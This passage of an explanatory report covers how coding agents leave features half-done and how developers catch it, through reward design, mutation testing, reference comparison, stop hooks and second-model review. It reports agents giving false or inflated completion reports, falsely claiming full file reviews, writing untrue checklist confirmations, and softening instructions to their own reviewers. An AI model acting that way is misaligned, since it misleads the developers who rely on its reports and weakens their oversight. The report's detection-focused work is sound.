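Training on examples selected by score raised the result by 1.91 points over training on the same number of random examples, but training on all the examples, good and bad, raised it more. The 1.91-point gain may be partly due to chance. During training on all the examples, the score went from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75 at successive checks, and at the first check the model trained on selected examples scored lower than the one trained on random examples.

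### Rewards for habits and for better tests

Much of this evidence comes from the company that trains the models, and some of the largest gains are on its private benchmarks. Independent work on other rewards also mostly measures success on tests. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judging model choose between an agent's possible next steps, using human-written criteria that favoured habits such as reproducing a fault before repairing it. They kept only the attempts that passed the tests. A model trained on these attempts passed more tests than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone. The criteria concern how the agent works, so they can reduce omissions only if good habits lead the agent to notice what it has left out.

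Yao and colleagues used past test results to write rubrics, then trained a model on rubric scores for unfinished attempts instead of on test results. The model solved 51.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete attempts and their test results. Attempts often ranked differently under the two rewards, yet the trained models passed about as many tests. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the habits a model learned from its reward, and a reward that reduced omissions might not change the score.

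*Orchard* (2026) addresses shallow completion more directly, with a rubric that bases 85% of the score on how well an agent checks its own work. This includes whether its tests go beyond "a single happy path" and whether an incomplete solution would fail them. The published scores, including the one for coverage of edge cases, rose during training. But a judging model assigned those scores using the same rubric, so the increase shows that the agent learned to satisfy the rubric, not that the features it built had fewer gaps.

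Other researchers reward the tests themselves. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model writes a test for a reported fault. The test earns nothing unless it fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct repair. Beyond that, the reward depends on how well it separates good attempts at a repair from bad ones:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct repairs that pass + share of incorrect repairs that fail) ÷ 2

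Suppose some exports handle commas correctly and others don't. A test with three plain orders passes them all, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 50%. Adding a comma to one product name raises it to 100%. This encourages a model to test commas, but only if an existing verifier has already marked the exports that mishandle them as incorrect. The method also halves the reward of an attempt that takes over eight more turns than the shortest attempt with the same reward, which could discourage a more careful search for edge cases. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a combined reward. One model writes both the repair and its test, and earns credit when the test catches deliberately broken versions.

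A developer can also change how much each existing test counts. Xu and colleagues point out that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to quality when most of the tests are trivial. If 30 tests of the export check its columns and one checks commas, an export that mishandles commas can still pass 97% of them. Their method, CodeLift, groups tests that the same attempts pass or fail, and gives more weight to groups that fewer attempts pass. The comma test would then count for more than the other 30 together. This weighting doesn't help if no test includes a comma.

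An agent that reads the project could write criteria for behaviour that has no tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that such criteria help in choosing between finished solutions, but leaves their use as a training reward to later work. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent writes the criteria from the task description and the code before the change. An agent in the shop's project could find the existing CSV writer and make its reuse a criterion. But the method gives tests and similar additions the lowest possible weight, and missing tests were among the most common faults METR found in agents' pull requests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running tests as the main reward for repairing reported faults, with other signals only as support. That is sensible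 for getting repairs that work, but untested behaviour would have little influence on training.

### Maintainers' decisions as a reward

Maintainers notice much that tests miss, so their decisions to merge or reject could serve as a reward, but a merge depends on more than the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analyzes 717 agent pull requests and concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent. In 15.4% of the merged ones, a reviewer had to step in explicitly. A reward for merging would give the agent full credit for a feature that a reviewer had helped to complete.

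A model trained to predict merges could also reward clear descriptions rather than complete code. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted acceptance from information available when a pull request was opened. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was above 0.95. High F1 scores are easier to reach when most requests are accepted. If maintainers accept 80% of requests, predicting acceptance every time already gives 0.89. The clarity of the request's text was among the most influential signals, so an agent rewarded by such a predictor could raise its score by describing the thin export more clearly, without adding any of the missing behaviour.

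## How shallow work is found

The thin export has a working button and a message that is true but incomplete, so neither gives the developer a reason to look further. To find what is missing, the developer needs expectations that don't come from the agent's code or report. They can write a list, take the expectations from another program, or discover them by using the feature.

### A list of behaviours, checked in the running product

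The simplest method is to list what the export should do and try each item. The developer should write the list before opening the agent's code, because it is easy to forget a behaviour that is missing from the code. Each item needs a starting situation, an action and a clearly defined expected result.

| Behaviour | Starting situation | Action | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas stay in their field | An order for "Lamp, brass" | Export, then open the file in a spreadsheet | The name fills one cell and the price is under its heading |
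| Customers without orders | A new account | Press the button | An empty table or a clear message |
| Large accounts | 50,000 generated orders | Press the button | A file with 50,000 orders |
| Privacy | Two customers, the second signed in | Open the first customer's export link | The server refuses |
| Helpful errors | The database is switched off | Press the button | The page tells the customer what to do |

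Anthropic used lists like this in an experiment with agents that build whole applications. Before writing each part, the agent had to agree with a second, evaluating agent on what would count as done. In a program for making video games, the list for the level editor stage had 27 criteria. Agreeing in advance also prevents the working agent from redefining the job once it knows which parts are hard.

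A check should examine the result itself wherever possible. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic ways of judging 120 attempts at tasks in ordinary computer programs. A script that read the program's state matched human verdicts on 113 attempts, while a model that looked at screenshots matched them on 95. A check of an export feature, for example, should count the rows in the downloaded file instead of relying on a "Download complete" message.

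A list misses any behaviour that nobody put on it. If the developer never thinks of refunds, an export that lists refunds as sales will pass. Some items also can't be checked from outside the code, such as whether the project now has two CSV writers. Setting up the test accounts takes most of the effort, but an automatic test can then recheck most of the items after every change.

### Comparison with a reference

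The developer can check the new order exporter against the shop's existing invoice exporter by giving both the same customers and product names and comparing the files. If the invoice file puts quotation marks around "Lamp, brass" and the order file doesn't, one of the two is probably wrong. The best input is a copy of last year's real orders, which will contain commas, accents and refunds that the developer may not have thought to test.

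Without a second program, the developer can test a rule that should always hold. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks a rule on each. For example, reading the exported file back should give the original orders. Metamorphic testing is for programs whose exact correct output is unknown, and it compares the results of related inputs. If the export accepts a date range, the January and February files together should contain the same orders as one file for both months.

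Comparing a program with a reference misses anything the reference also lacks. The invoice export, for example, may have no progress indicator either. Comparison also raises false alarms where the two programs differ for good reason, and someone has to sort these out.

Agents can do much of the comparing. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer reports that agents were very good at finding problems in long input-output pairs when told where to look, often making about 100 tool calls per comparison. But after carefully inspecting one or two pairs, Claude Code would write a script to compare the rest instead of looking at each one. To prevent this, the programmer gave it about five pairs per conversation.

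### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether a feature's tests would notice a fault. The developer starts with tests that all pass, makes a copy of the program with one small fault (a mutant), and runs the tests again. In the terms that *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses, the tests kill the mutant if their results change, and otherwise it survives. After many mutants, the developer calculates:

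mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

Suppose an agent has written a good order export but only one test, which uses three plain orders. The developer makes eight mutants, which are copies of the code with one deliberate bug each. The test catches the three that leave out the headings, drop the last order and swap two columns. It misses the five that stop quoting commas, crash on an empty account, show refunds as sales, skip the check on who owns the orders, and use the wrong time zone for evening orders. The mutation score is therefore 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Adding one test for commas and another for an empty account raises it to 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, mutation testing is a stronger measure of a test suite than coverage.

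Faults planted in existing code can't reveal missing code, but a developer who plants them by working through a list of requirements can still find it. For example, if a requirement is to handle commas, the developer looks for the line that does this in order to break it, and finds that it doesn't exist.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) also started from requirements. They wrote a detailed specification for each of 165 open-source applications and made an average of 74 mutants per application, each of which breaks a single requirement. Agents then had to write a test suite from the specification alone. Claude Opus 5's suites killed 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's killed 50.1%, while those of the other four models each killed less than 40%.

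The tests were weak but seldom wrong. About 95% of those written by the two best models passed on the original program, as they should. The same models could build the applications from the specifications, and their versions passed about 92% of the reference tests. Letting agents run the original program did not raise their scores, which suggests that they understood the requirements but failed to choose inputs that would expose the bugs. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. Opus 5's test supplied two paths and caught the bug, while GPT-5.6 Sol's supplied one and missed it.

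Opus 5's tests caught far more of the planted faults in Pasternak and colleagues' study than in *TestSuiteBench*, but the agents in that study could read the finished code and the faults were simpler. The faults in *TestSuiteBench* are also hard to catch by accident, since 73% of them are caught by only one reference test each.

An average suite cost $10.56 and took 37 minutes with Opus 5, or $2.18 and 12 minutes with Astra. Mutation testing then runs the whole suite once per mutant, so a one-minute suite with 74 mutants takes more than an hour. A person also has to examine the surviving mutants, because some don't change the program's behaviour. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cautions that earlier studies of how well mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs mostly used tests written by people, so their conclusions may not hold for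 tests written by models.

### Using the feature as a customer would

A developer can also set the list aside and try to do what the customer wants to do, such as using the export to work out how much they spent last year. The developer signs in to a realistic account, downloads the file, opens it in a spreadsheet and adds up the amounts. The total will be wrong if refunds look like sales, and meaningless if euros and dollars aren't labeled, so this test can reveal two omissions that the developer may not have thought to list. The developer can also check what happens when the button is clicked twice and whether it can be reached with the keyboard alone, which takes a few more seconds.

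Shallow work can take little effort to find, as Anthropic's experiment shows. A single agent built a game maker, and the first screen looked much as the engineer had expected. The characters appeared in the game, but none of them responded to the controls because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. Nothing on the screen indicated the fault. In a later run, an agent built a music program that would also look finished in a screenshot, but its record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

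*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a similar case from a real session. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every database command began with a comment and the new routine discarded any command that did.

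Clicking through an application is a poor way to find problems that appear only under rare conditions. A developer who plays one customer won't find out whether that customer can see another's orders unless they deliberately try it, and they won't notice duplicate code. This method also takes a person's time for every release, unless an agent does the clicking.

### Checking which code runs

A feature can work even though the component that the agent delivered does nothing. The no-op replacement that Ma and colleagues used on their table libraries detects this reliably. A quicker check is to add a temporary log message at the start of the new function and press the button. If no message appears, something else produced the file. This check would have shown within minutes that the program never called the new functions in the refactoring that Opus 4.5 left half done.

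Gao traced which line of a test caused each recorded event. In Qwen's faulty repair of Django, none of the flushes came from the line that calls flush, while in the correct repairs one did. Gao also describes a test run in which neither of the two requested sets of tests began, because the Devstral model had used an undefined name in a function that Django's test program needs to start. In one attempt, the agent still claimed a fix. Checking the number of tests that ran, as well as the number that failed, is enough to catch this.

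Such claims also appear in *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents. In six final reports on the agents they had built, the coding agents made unsupported claims. Four of these reports included claims that code worked or had been verified, although the code covered by the claim had never run in its final form. This can happen when an agent tests a version, changes it, and reports the earlier result. The developer can avoid the problem by rerunning the tests on the exact files they received.

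These checks cost minutes, but they establish only that the right code ran. The thin export would pass all of them.

### Signs in a hand-off message

The agent's final message can't prove that a feature is complete, but a reviewer can use it to decide where to look. A long list of achievements is a reason to check what the list omits. For example, a message about an export feature might tick off the button, the download, the columns and the headings separately, when all four items describe the same demonstrated case.

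Limitations mentioned in passing deserve the most attention. Greenblatt writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that some messages had a limitations section, but its wording did not make clear that the model had skipped part of the job. When a reviewing agent pointed out a gap, the working agent might call it future work, or say it needed no solution because it was documented as a limitation. The developer can ask whether the customer would accept each such explanation.

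Another sign of shallow work is a report that offers passing unit tests as proof that the whole feature works. All 14 unit tests may pass because a function formats a row correctly, even though nobody has pressed the button in a browser. Claims about "all" or "every" are easy to test. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, the programmer told an agent to remove every regular expression (a pattern for matching text) from the code. The agent left some in but reported that it had removed them all, which a search of the files can disprove.

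Confident reports are often wrong. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. Resolving such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

A model's admission that work is incomplete is more reliable than its claim that work is complete. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports on building or improving agents contradicted the records, and the model had claimed completion in all nine. None of the 21 reports in which it admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. The numbers are small, and an honest admission about one gap doesn't rule out others, but a developer can reasonably spend less time verifying that a part is missing than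 verifying that it works.

### Review by a second model

A second model can look for gaps that the first one left. The developer opens a new session, supplies the original request and the code but not the first model's report, and asks which expected behaviours are missing and how to demonstrate each gap. For the export, a useful answer would be a product name that breaks the file.

Greenblatt found that such reviews gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told the reviewer to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder work, a confident write-up could convince a reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. Reviewers did better when he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, though write-ups still occasionally misled them. When the working agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a milder review.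 Developers can guard against this by writing the reviewer's instructions themselves.

Controlled studies support the claim that reviewers are easily misled. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), telling two models that code had already passed an automatic analysis almost stopped them from finding its flaws. Without being told this, one of them, Llama 3.1, had found half of the overlong functions. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Each model's score was the chance that it would find a false success more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with a checklist or the full specification, because they took confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier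 trained on word frequencies scored 0.83.

Those judges are older models, and newer ones can do better when given the right task. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work, using a list of ways that reports go wrong. Its macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93%. It scored about 13 points lower when asked only to find any unfaithful claims. This agrees with Greenblatt's experience that reviewers need to know what to look for. However, a feature can still be thin when the report about it is honest.

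A reviewer may also fail to read the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit easily in each model's context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Unopened files are easy to detect because the harness logs which files a reviewer opens.

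### Missed defects and false alarms

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known defects model reviewers find. It had nine reviewing systems comment on 174 pull requests linked to faults that the projects later repaired. The best systems found about a third of the defects. GPT-5-mini, when given a chance to revise its own review, found the most, with 33.7% of all defects and 48.8% of severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it finds.

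One third is less discouraging than it sounds, because the projects had merged all of these pull requests, and any human review they received had let the defects through. The study doesn't include new human reviews for comparison, and the models it tested are no longer the best available.

False alarms are the other drawback. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models small functions, each in a correct and a faulty version, and asked whether the code met its description. The models could not run the code. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, on three standard problem sets.

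| Problems | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| MBPP | 6.6% | 5.4% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| QuixBugs | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Asking the model for an explanation and a fix made it stricter, and it rejected correct code more often. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 73.2%.

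Suppose 20 of 100 functions are faulty and the reviewer performs as Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval when it gave only verdicts. It rejects almost all of the 20 faulty functions and about 21 of the 80 correct ones, so about half of its alarms are false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that people at one company took about 10 minutes to check an automatic warning, or 3 minutes with a model's explanation. At those rates, checking the 21 false alarms would take about three and a half hours without explanations, or one hour with them.

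Some of these "false" alarms may be useful for finding shallow completion. Jin and Chen attribute 14.1% of the wrongful rejections to requirements that the description didn't contain. Adding requirements is an error when a function is small and fully described, but a reviewer of the export has to add some, like the comma, or it will find nothing missing. The difficulty is getting it to add those without also inventing many that aren't needed.

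Running the code settles many of these disputes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, even though some had been told to argue against the finding. A single practical test disproved it. Similarly, a reviewer who claims that the export mishandles commas can be asked for a file that shows it.

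*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents make human inspection unnecessary. It concedes that models from the same family may have the same blind spots when writing and reviewing code, and that a model may silently approve a change when a person would say they were unsure. Given the detection rates in *CR-Bench-v2*, a model's approval is not enough reason to release the export, but its objections are worth reading.

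### Checklists, stopping rules and fresh agents

A developer can build some of these checks into the harness so the agent must pass them before it stops. When Greenblatt tried this with Opus 4.5, an exit checklist that included a review of the original instructions helped somewhat, and a compulsory review by a second agent helped further. General instructions to be thorough and to resist stopping early often had no effect, much as a prompt to cover all edge cases did not produce more complete features in SlopCodeBench.

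The checklist worked properly only with a stop hook, a rule in the harness that intervenes when the agent tries to finish. Greenblatt's hook let the agent finish only after it had written a set sentence saying that it had completed the whole list. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. It also tended to fix a few problems and skip the remaining steps, so he made it restart the list from the top each time. For the export, a hook could run a script that downloads files for five test accounts and checks them, instead of relying on the agent's own report.

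Greenblatt also used a planning agent that divided the job into smaller tasks, reviewed the results, and added a task for anything missing. A new worker with an empty context window often did the missing part. The whole arrangement "mostly" solved the problem of unfinished work, but it slowed the work and caused various kinds of bloat. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on unproductive steps, yet without one it often skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter list with separate reviews. These are one user's impressions, and he doubts that a general-purpose set-up would have worked as well as the checks he tailored to each problem.

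Anthropic's experiment tested a similar division of labour, with one agent to plan, one to build and one to evaluate. The evaluator used the running application in a browser and could reject a stage of the work, returning it to the builder with a list of faults. With Opus 4.5, this setup cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game. The improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone, because the planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features and each setup was run only once.

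The evaluator was poor at first. It found real problems, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and revised its instructions several times. It still missed faults in parts of the application it had not explored thoroughly.

Fresh agents helped with a different problem. Sonnet 4.5 would start to wrap up when it estimated that it was near its context limit, and summarising the conversation didn't stop this. Handing the job to a new agent with a written note did, but it used more tokens, took longer and made the harness more complicated. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 largely doesn't do this, but Greenblatt often saw that model finish just before its context ran out, perhaps because his tasks were harder to check.

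With Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluation to the end of the run and found it unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone. It was still useful for a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in its second round, that the record button still didn't capture sound. That expense would be justified for a script with five test accounts, but hardly for an export button.

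### What project records reveal

Some omissions are found only after release, and a project's history can help trace where they were introduced. When a developer fixes a fault, `git blame` shows which earlier change last modified each repaired line, and that change usually belongs to a pull request. Pereira and colleagues built their benchmark this way. They started with 2,294 repaired problems and kept 584, discarding those that a model judged impossible to detect from the code and those that could not be traced to exactly one pull request.

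If a customer complains about shifted columns, the shop's developer will change the line that joins the fields with commas, and git blame will trace that line to the agent's export code. A shop that records such fixes for a year can see which features needed repairs and what kind. Keeping the record takes little effort, and every entry is a fault that someone thought was worth fixing.

Omissions are harder to trace than mistakes. When a developer adds a missing check that an order belongs to the user requesting it, the new lines have no earlier change to trace. If somebody has reformatted the file since the original change, `git blame` points to the reformatting. A later repair may also be unrelated to shallow work. For example, when a shop that sold only in euros begins to sell in dollars, its export needs a currency column that nobody could have expected before.

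Kraishan's 90-day study counted reverts, which are an even poorer guide to completeness. Many gaps are never recorded. For example, a customer with 50,000 orders may ask the support desk for the file, and one who can't use a mouse may give up on the button without telling anyone.
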